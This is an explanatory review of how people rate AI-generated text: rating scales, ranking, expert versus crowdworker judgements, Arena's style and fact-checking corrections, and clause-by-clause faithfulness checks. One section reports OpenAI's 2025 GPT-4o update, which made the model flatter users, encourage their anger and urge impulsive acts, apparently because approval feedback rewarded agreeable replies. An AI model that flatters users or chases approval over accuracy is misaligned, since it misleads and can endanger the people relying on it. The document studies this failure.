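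The researchers' figures are rough. The sample had only about 60 answers for each tone, if it was evenly spread, and the people checking the answers knew what the experiment was about. The unsure answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems alone to explain.

The crowdworkers were already giving detailed feedback. They answered a separate question about factual accuracy and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Asking them whether Answer A in the warfarin example contains a factual error doesn't help much if they have no time to look up ibuprofen.

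Impressions of the whole answer also affected the detailed marks. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Such an answer is off topic but no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that people formed a general opinion first and let it influence every later rating.

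Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. People may reward confidence, or better answers may sound more confident. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. All these systems are now far out of date, so the exact weights and error rates probably don't apply to current chatbots.

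### The reasons experts give

Experts with more time pay attention to different things. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with a degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of long answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs had a GPT-3 answer and a popular human answer, and others had two human answers. The experts chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and 260 judgements cost $845.

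Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier OpenAI project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

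The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any given quality. The crowdworkers mentioned conciseness and specificity more often despite writing less, so their greater interest in those qualities is the more convincing difference.

People also don't always know why they chose something. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, not far below the 80% of the time that two experts agreed with each other. Length may have swayed them, or the longer answers may have been more complete, which is what the experts said they wanted. In the older crowdworker data, the longer answer won 48% to 61% of the time, depending on the source, so people don't always prefer length.

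The experts agreed 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random, so they shared a good deal of their judgement. Agreement varied by field, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to experts valuing different qualities, but their conclusion that an overall score for a long answer isn't meaningful goes too far given how often the experts agreed.

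### Fixing the criteria in advance

Researchers can reduce the effect of raters' personal priorities by telling them what should count. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) did this for 7,323 comparisons of long answers in English and Chinese. The 1,618 questions came from exams and Reddit, and each had an expert-checked reference answer. Annotators picked out the key points in the reference, looked for them in both answers, and chose the more informative and complete answer or called a tie. They could ignore material unrelated to the main point. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and two annotators working independently reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65.

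That is as high as the best field in Xu and colleagues' study, but the key points may not be the only reason. The questions were different, ties were allowed, and annotators had to reach 90% consistency on practice examples before they could start.

The annotators checked the answers point by point but recorded a single choice for each pair, so a coarse verdict can come from a detailed reading. The method depends on the reference, however. If the reference for the back-pain question didn't mention ibuprofen, an annotator might treat Answer A's seventh sentence as harmless extra material.

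Fan and colleagues also tested how well people and programs could reproduce these verdicts. Three new annotators with doctorates matched them 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese, an average of 80%. The best program in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 61%, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% in a separate test. The programs were especially bad at recognising ties. On pairs that people had called equal, the best program, GPT-4o, was right only 9% of the time in English and 15% in Chinese. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

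Always choosing the longer answer was right 43% of the time in English and 53% in Chinese, compared with 68% for Xu and colleagues' experts. Part of the gap arises because the length rule almost never predicts a tie, so it gets nearly all the tied pairs wrong.

### Breaking preferences into factors

Instead of asking people for their reasons, researchers can measure the texts. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, defined 13 factors, such as length, fluency and the share of invented facts, and gave each one a score:

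factor score = (pairs where the preferred text has more of it − pairs where it has less) / (all pairs, including ties)

If the preferred text is longer in 80 pairs out of 100 and shorter in the other 20, the score for length is 0.6. A score near zero means the factor has little to do with the preference.

For summaries of Reddit posts, people's choices were most closely related to whether the summary matched the original's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594). People slightly disliked words that weren't in the original (−0.167). Oh and colleagues then had language models write summaries that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. The main difference between the models' "good" and "bad" summaries was length, with a factor score of 0.978 for GPT-4o.

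This doesn't show that GPT-4o rates longer summaries higher, because writing a short summary may just be the easiest way to produce a bad one on request. When the models chose between existing texts, the factors that influenced them were much closer to those that influenced people. The best correlation between a model's ranking of the factors and the human ranking was 0.822 when models chose between texts and 0.289 when they wrote them.

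The method scores one factor at a time, so its results don't show whether people want a summary to match the original's formality or want something that usually comes with it. A program measured most of the factors, and GPT-4o itself judged intent and formality. Hosking and colleagues' regression weighed all the errors together, which separates their effects better, but it relied on crowdworkers to find the errors.

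### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes to GPT‑4o was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are coarse, with only two options, and come only from users who choose to click. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable replies, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

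This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs feedback. The update also included memory changes and newer data, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a version trained without the feedback. The explanation is still plausible, partly because people rate an answer before they know how its advice turns out. The back-pain patient, for example, could give Answer A a thumbs-up an hour before taking the ibuprofen.

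OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision.

The detailed evaluations failed too, because none of them measured sycophancy, and the only warning came from testers' overall impression of the model. This makes the episode a weaker example than it often seems of why developers need more than overall approval. The testers had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so their experience probably mattered more than the form of their feedback.

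### Correcting votes for length and formatting

The votes on Chatbot Arena are also overall verdicts, and the site's operators have tried to remove the effects of style from them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that ran the site at the time, describes the first correction. LMSYS added an extra term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

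Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. The full version has a separate z and γ for each of length, headers, bold text and lists. The strengths, r, then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives a value of 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the values so that the effects of different features were comparable.

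Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one rescaled unit longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 56% of the time instead of 50%. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the value for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists.

An advantage of a few percentage points was enough to change the rankings, because many models were close together.

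| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Of the 20 models that LMSYS listed in the overall ranking, 5 kept their place, 9 moved by one to three places and 6 moved by four or more. The correction had little effect on the top few models and a large effect on some smaller ones that had ranked surprisingly high.

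Developers have reason to care about these votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to do well on human preference. The site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their rules.

The operators have since corrected for more than length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published under the site's later name, LMArena, added corrections for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the operators went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for search in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

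Some of the biases are unrelated to the answers. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

### Checking facts separately

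Correcting for style cannot show whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, added an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. A program splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those it can check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality. By default, factuality counts for 25% of the combined ranking and votes for the rest.

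This changes the unit of judgement from a whole answer to a claim, although people still vote on whole answers. In the warfarin example, Answer B would win on factuality because one of Answer A's claims is false. But a wrong date would count against Answer A as much as the advice about ibuprofen, because every claim has the same weight.

Arena checked more than two million claims and found that 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Models that did well with voters were only slightly more factual than those that did badly. Preference scores rose over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models became steadily more factual.

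That is good evidence that a model can become more popular without becoming more accurate, but weaker evidence that voters ignore errors. The figures are averages for whole models, and if most claims are true, many pairs of answers may hardly differ in accuracy. The automated checks can also be wrong.

### Causes that votes can't settle

LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational. A model may answer a reasoning question at greater length because it explains each step, and the explanation may also make the answer better. Correcting for length would then remove credit the model deserved, so a rise in rank after the correction doesn't prove that voters had been unfair to a model.

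To separate length from quality, researchers would need to show randomly chosen voters the same content at different lengths. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Hosking and colleagues came closer to such a test by deliberately changing the models' tone, but their instructions also changed how much the models said and how often the models were wrong.

The people in these studies also judged text in very different situations. Arena's visitors usually vote on answers to their own questions. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to imagine that they had sent the request. Xu and colleagues' experts worked outside any real conversation and could spend half an hour on a question. A bias that appears in one group may therefore be weaker or absent in another.

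Neither OpenAI nor Arena reports asking a matched group of users for detailed feedback on the same answers, so we don't know whether more specific questions would have led the same users to catch the sycophancy or care less about length. One reason to doubt it is that the crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in authoritative-sounding answers.

### The case for overall votes

An overall vote can reflect anything a reader values, including qualities no researcher thought to list. Xu and colleagues found that ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality, and they note that earlier research on long answers had never measured it. Hosking and colleagues left ease of understanding off their list of ten errors because it was too subjective, so only their overall 1-to-5 scores could reflect it.

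Style can also be useful. Arena argues that rewarding it isn't a mistake, because a chatbot has to communicate well. For example, a patient with back pain may be more likely to notice the signs that call for a doctor if they're listed briefly under a clear heading. Removing the effect of formatting from the votes would also remove the credit for that benefit.

This defence is strongest for qualities that people can judge as they read. Readers know whether they understood an answer and liked its tone, and an expert can't correct them on either. But they can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin just by reading a confident sentence that says it is.

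## Experiments that change the rating scale

The easiest way to make feedback finer is to add points to the rating scale. Raters still read the whole text and give it one rating. Ranking several texts instead of scoring each one is nearly as easy. Experiments with people suggest that ranking sometimes helps and that going beyond about seven points on a scale adds little.

### Where longer scales stop helping

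Psychologists have disagreed about the best number of points on a rating scale since 1924, when a study recommended seven. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate five aspects of the service, such as promptness and cleanliness, at a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated all five aspects on each of eleven scales, in random order, and 129 repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. These are the results for eight of the scales.

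| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with a separate overall rating | How well the scale let people express their feelings (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

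Ratings became more stable as the scale increased to about seven points, then levelled off. The 101-point scale was significantly less stable than the eight- and nine-point scales. The differences in the third column are too small to be significant. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points, but even the two-point scale did fairly well.

The last column shows a much larger effect. Raters felt that the two-point scale hardly let them express themselves and that the 101-point scale was best for this, though they also found it the slowest and hardest to use. Raters can therefore feel much better able to express themselves on a scale without giving much better data.

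The two-point scale might do worse on generated text. For the third column, Preston and Colman added up each person's five ratings, so even two points per question gave six possible totals, while a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer has only two possible values. The second column also compares people with themselves, whereas evaluations of text usually depend on whether different raters agree. Preston and Colman cite a 1985 computer simulation in which agreement between raters rose as the scale went up to seven points, then hardly improved between seven and 100.

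### Why extra points add so little

A simple calculation explains why the benefit runs out. Suppose an answer's true quality lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and raters' impressions of it vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 15. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 225. If raters then have to round their impressions to the nearest step on a scale, the rounding adds a variance of about

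(width of a step)² / 12

This is the variance of an error equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step on either side. The figures below are illustrative.

| Steps on the scale | Width of a step | Variance added by rounding | Total variance | Ratings needed to match 100 unrounded ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 208 | 433 | 193 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 258 | 115 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 17 | 242 | 108 |
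| 10 | 10 | 8 | 233 | 104 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 225 | 100 |

Going from a two-point scale to a five-point scale reduces the variance by 175. Going from five points to a 100-point slider reduces it by only another 33, because most of the remaining variance comes from the raters' own inconsistency, which no scale can remove. A developer with five-point ratings would gain about as much precision from collecting 15% more of them as from switching to the slider.

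Averaging several ratings also produces a finer scale. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* that three raters using a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages. Inconsistency among raters helps too. For example, two answers worth 68 and 74 both belong in the step from 60 to 80, so a perfectly consistent rater would give them the same score. But if ratings had a standard deviation of 15, about 34% of raters would put the better answer in the top step, compared with 21% for the other, so the averages would differ. This also makes rounding less likely to put two systems in the wrong order.

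The calculation is rough for two steps because it treats rounding as random noise that averages out. If the two steps count as 25 and 75, an answer worth 95 can never average more than 75, however many people rate it. The result also depends on how consistent raters are. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 3, the variance would be 9, and rounding to five steps would add nearly four times as much. Longer scales are therefore most useful when raters are very consistent.

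### Seven points against a line

If the calculation is about right, replacing a seven-point scale with a continuous one should make too small a difference to show up reliably in ordinary experiments. *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared the two kinds of scale in six experiments. Some raters ticked one of seven described categories. Others moved a pointer along an unmarked line, and the computer recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100. Groups of 22 university staff rated weather forecasts, and groups of eight linguistics students rated short descriptions that picked out one object from a set of pictures.

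The table gives the results from the first run of each experiment. Kendall's W measures agreement on the order of the texts, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The last two columns show how many pairs of systems (including human writers) differed significantly.

| What raters judged | Agreement, seven points | Agreement, line | Pairs separated, seven points | Pairs separated, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
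| Clarity of descriptions | 0.60 | 0.47 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Fluency of descriptions | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Clarity of forecasts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Readability of forecasts | 0.53 | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

Neither scale was consistently better. The largest gap in agreement was on the clarity of descriptions, and it disappeared when the same students used the line scale a second time and their agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Repeating the experiment changed the result about as much as changing the scale did. The two scales gave nearly interchangeable average scores for each system, with correlations of at least 0.94 between their first runs.

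Belz and Kow could also check validity, which is unusual. A separate experiment, in which people tried to find the right object from each description, gave an outside measure of clarity. Its correlation with the clarity ratings was 0.91 for the seven-point scale and 0.87 and 0.93 for the two runs with the line. Belz and Kow recommend using lines more widely, partly because their raters strongly preferred them. Raters' preference is a sensible way to choose between two scales that work equally well, but it isn't evidence that the line gives better data.

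In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a slider. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, and each review received ten ratings in each format.

| Format | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of ten raters' average | Correlation with the reviewer's own star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled points | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
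| Slider | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.877 |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations. The seven-point scale and the slider were equally reliable, while the blank line, on which raters clicked to place their own mark, was less reliable. The slider and the line are both continuous, so the number of positions can't explain the difference between them. Most of that difference disappeared with ten raters.

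Han and colleagues still recommend the slider because it was the quickest format overall and a single slider rating best matched the results of a much more expensive ranking method. But their raters were judging the feelings in text written by people, which is easier than judging the quality of generated text. When Han and colleagues used the slider for replies in a conversation, most of them from chatbots, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3. The difficulty of the judgement seems to have mattered far more than the choice between points and a slider.

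### Scoring against a reference text

In magnitude estimation, raters see a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100, and score other texts in proportion to it, so a text that seems twice as good gets 200. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) compared this method with a six-point scale and with their own version, RankME, in which raters also score the competing texts relative to one another. Three crowdworkers rated each of 300 short restaurant descriptions, 100 from each of three systems. The intraclass correlations below come from tasks in which raters judged one quality at a time.

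| Quality | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME did best on all three criteria, but the improvement was small for informativeness, where raters could check the description against a list of facts. The experiment also doesn't show that the longer scale helped, because magnitude estimation adds a reference text as well, and RankME adds a direct comparison on top of that. When Novikova and colleagues reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ranked the systems with a standard algorithm, they got the same rankings. With only three systems this is weak evidence, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the comparison.

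The way the researchers asked the questions sometimes affected agreement more than the scale did. When workers rated all three qualities in a single task, agreement on overall quality was 0.02 with the six-point scale and 0.10 with RankME. Asking about each quality separately raised the six-point figure to 0.41. Switching to either new scale then produced a smaller gain. In the combined task, the six-point scale had the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93.

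*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tests four designs on replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 crowdworkers each. One group used a six-point scale. Two groups scored replies against a human reply, whose value was always 100 for one group and calculated by a program for the other. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

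| Measure | Six-point scale | Reference fixed at 100 | Reference with calculated value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability: consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence: agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence: consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between readability and coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
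| Average time in minutes | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |

The first four rows are intraclass correlations. The agreement version drops when some raters are harsher than others, while the consistency version ignores such differences. Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that the six-point scale is the least reliable, which is true for agreement. But for consistency, it tied with ranking on readability and beat two of the other designs on coherence. Much of the scale's low agreement came from some raters being more generous than others, which researchers can partly correct for afterwards.

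The design with the reference fixed at 100 looks best, but its 0.95 for readability was not statistically significant, and its raters took about 30% longer than those with the six-point scale. They also gave closely related scores for readability and coherence, whereas raters with the six-point scale treated the two as almost separate. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If everyone's scores for both qualities stay close to the reference, raters will agree more without judging the replies any better.

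### Ranking instead of rating

Comparing texts directly avoids the problem of generous and harsh raters. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on fluency and clarity. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts on a scale; in the other, they chose the better of two texts and indicated how strongly they preferred it. People were more consistent with themselves and with one another when they compared texts. Differences between systems also explained more of the variation in their judgements, so more of those differences were significant.

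That advantage depends on what people are comparing. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used 100 news articles with five summaries each, four from programs and one reference. Crowdworkers either scored the summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked all five from best to worst without ties. They judged coherence in one task and repetition in another, with 60 workers for each version of each task.

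| Quality and format | Agreement on individual summaries (Krippendorff's alpha) | Correlation between system scores from two halves of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, scores | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranks | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, scores | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranks | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable for coherence and less reliable for repetition, probably because summaries varied a good deal in coherence, while most of the scores for repetition were 7, meaning that the summary didn't repeat itself at all. Workers who had to rank five summaries with little or no repetition often ordered them arbitrarily, and some told the researchers that this made the task difficult.

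The same problem would arise with dangerous medical advice. If four out of five answers about back pain contain no dangerous claims, a physician can reliably identify the unsafe one but has no basis for ranking the other four on safety. Allowing ties or asking about each answer separately would help. Ranking is better suited to qualities that nearly every text has to some degree, such as coherence.

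The last column of the table shows how consistent the systems' average scores were. Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves that shared no workers or articles, then compared the averages from each half. The two halves gave very similar results for the systems, even though workers agreed poorly about individual summaries. A developer who only wants to compare systems may therefore gain little from a better scale. Steen and Markert also found that a fixed budget was better spent on judging many summaries once each than on collecting several judgements of the same summary.

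Claims that one system is better than another may be unreliable because common significance tests treat every judgement as independent, although the same worker usually judges many summaries. In simulations where all the systems were equally good, this mistake produced up to eight times as many false findings of a difference as expected.

### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that scoring answers individually and comparing them directly gave different results in about 60% of cases. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers and, separately, direct comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then converted the scores into preferences and compared the two sets of results for 500 pairs.

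| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie, although Bansal and colleagues describe them all as contradictory preferences. The two formats gave opposite winners for only about one pair in seven, but the share rises to about a third among pairs for which both formats gave a winner.

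Some of this conflict would have appeared even if everyone had used the same format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63% agreement between scores and comparisons. The two calculations combine people's judgements somewhat differently, but the similar results suggest that ordinary disagreement could account for much of the 60%. Raters also tended to see the mismatched pairs as close in quality.

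Changing the format can still change the outcome of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 requests, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers from 1 to 7 instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The last two figures are too close to show that training on scores was better, but training on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

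### How stable a preference is

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. They graded their preference on a five-option scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Only one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

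| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Nearly a third of the choices did not keep their direction, even though people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some of these changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. "Slightly better" choices were the least stable, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. But with only ten people and 75 pairs, the gap between 58.6% and 73.9% could easily be due to chance.

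The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs labeled "much better." This is a reasonable use of graded preferences because the label only has to identify choices that people are more likely to repeat, and doesn't have to be worth a particular number of points. However, the test leaves out close cases, so the reward model's accuracy will probably look better than it would on ordinary pairs.

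The result is also relevant to the proposal to measure how strong people's preferences are by asking them the same question several times. Many people didn't repeat their first choice when asked again three days later, so a second judgement could add information, at least after a gap that long.

### The length of the texts

Most of these studies used short texts. One of the object descriptions in Belz and Kow's experiments was "the small blue fan", and their forecasts were a line or two long. The restaurant descriptions were also short. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), which compared 62 systems that write such descriptions, gives an example from the same collection: "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers." Steen and Markert's news summaries were longer, and Bansal and colleagues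 limited the answers in their 500 pairs to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

The finding that extra points on the scale add little probably holds for longer texts too. Raters have more to weigh in a long answer, so their overall scores are likely to vary more, and rounding would matter even less. If the standard deviation in the earlier calculation were 25 instead of 15, rounding to five steps would increase the variance by only about 5%.

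It's harder to say whether the advantage of ranking would carry over to other kinds of text. A rater can easily compare two restaurant descriptions, but ranking five pages of medical advice means remembering each page while reading the next. In the earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk, comparing improved accuracy little or not at all when people judged paragraphs for spelling mistakes or advertising taglines for quality.

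The calculation also covers only random errors, which partly cancel out when several people rate the same text. If most raters skim past the claim about ibuprofen, their ratings will be wrong in the same direction, and neither a longer scale nor a ranking will reveal the error.

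## Experiments that split a long text into parts or criteria

The main argument for dividing a long text into small units is that raters can't easily skim past a sentence if they have to judge each one separately. A checklist works in a similar way, by directing raters' attention to particular things. In experiments, raters usually agree more when they use either method. However, some of that improvement is simple arithmetic, and agreement on a list of criteria is less useful if the criteria are poor.

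### Judging summaries clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers about summaries of at least 150 words. Only 44 of the papers had people evaluate summaries that long. In 37 of the 44, raters judged the whole summary at once, and in 6 they judged sentences or other small pieces. Only 12 of the papers reported how well the raters agreed.

The researchers then collected both kinds of judgement on the same 120 summaries. Some were of science fiction stories and the rest were of biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, while the originals were thousands of words long. Raters judged only faithfulness, meaning whether the original supports what the summary states.

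For the fine-grained version, Krishna and colleagues split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and a summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. For the coarse version, three raters scored the whole summary, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. The table shows the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, averaged across summaries, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

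| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The summarising programs tended to copy from the articles, so for half of the summaries, the researchers stopped the programs from reusing any run of six words. The third row covers these summaries. Judging by clause helped least with them, probably because a claim in new words takes more work to check. Current chatbots reword most of what they summarise, so this row may be the best guide to how the method would work on their summaries.

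The systems ranked in the same order under both formats. A developer who only wanted to know which system was most faithful could have used either one, though the whole-summary scores would have given less certainty.

### How much of the gain is averaging

Averaging many judgements makes scores vary less, even if each judgement is no better than before. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, which is about right for 200 words, and a rater gets each clause wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the rater's score is

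100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 6.7

That is almost exactly the figure for the story summaries. If the raters tossed a coin for every clause, the standard deviation would be 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2, which is still lower than every figure in the whole-summary column. Yet the scores would be worthless, because good and bad summaries would both average 50.

A smaller spread is therefore evidence of better measurement only if it is smaller relative to the differences between texts, and random errors shrink the measured differences too. With a 10% error rate, a summary with 18 supported clauses out of 20 would average 82 instead of 90, and one with 14 would average 66 instead of 70. That 16-point gap is 2.4 times the standard deviation of 6.7. Whole-summary scores with a standard deviation of 18.5 would separate the two summaries equally well if raters placed them 44 points apart.

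The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. But a rater who misunderstands the plot of a story might get many clauses wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between errors were 0.2, the standard deviation would be 14.7 instead of 6.7, and splitting the summary would help much less.

Krishna and colleagues' raters agreed well above chance on individual clauses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the articles. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 clauses they had altered to be false with 50 unaltered ones, and raters identified 93% correctly. This is direct evidence that the clause ratings were valid, but the researchers didn't give the whole-summary raters a comparable test.

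They did find another sign that the clause scores were more informative. They calculated how closely human scores correlated with several automatic measures, and how much those correlations varied with the choice of raters. For the article summaries, the range of uncertainty in the correlations averaged 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. The coin-tossing problem doesn't explain this result, because squeezing every score into a narrower range leaves a correlation unchanged.

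Different raters might explain part of this result. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project. For the articles, Krishna and colleagues hired three new people, so that earlier work on the clauses wouldn't influence them. The clause raters had all scored at least 85% on a qualifying test. Choosing good raters can matter as much as choosing a format. In early trials of a similar test, freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right and Mechanical Turk workers got 62%. However, two of the three people who scored whole article summaries had doctorates in biomedical fields, so they weren't obviously less capable than the clause raters.

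### Judging only half the clauses

In the test with altered clauses, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for 20 clauses. Highlighting relevant passages in the original story didn't make them faster overall, although it helped with the first few clauses. Krishna and colleagues therefore tested whether raters could judge a random selection of clauses instead of all of them.

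Scores based on half the clauses had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. The paper's abstract reports only the 0.89. Some of the correlation is automatic, because the selected clauses also count towards the full score.

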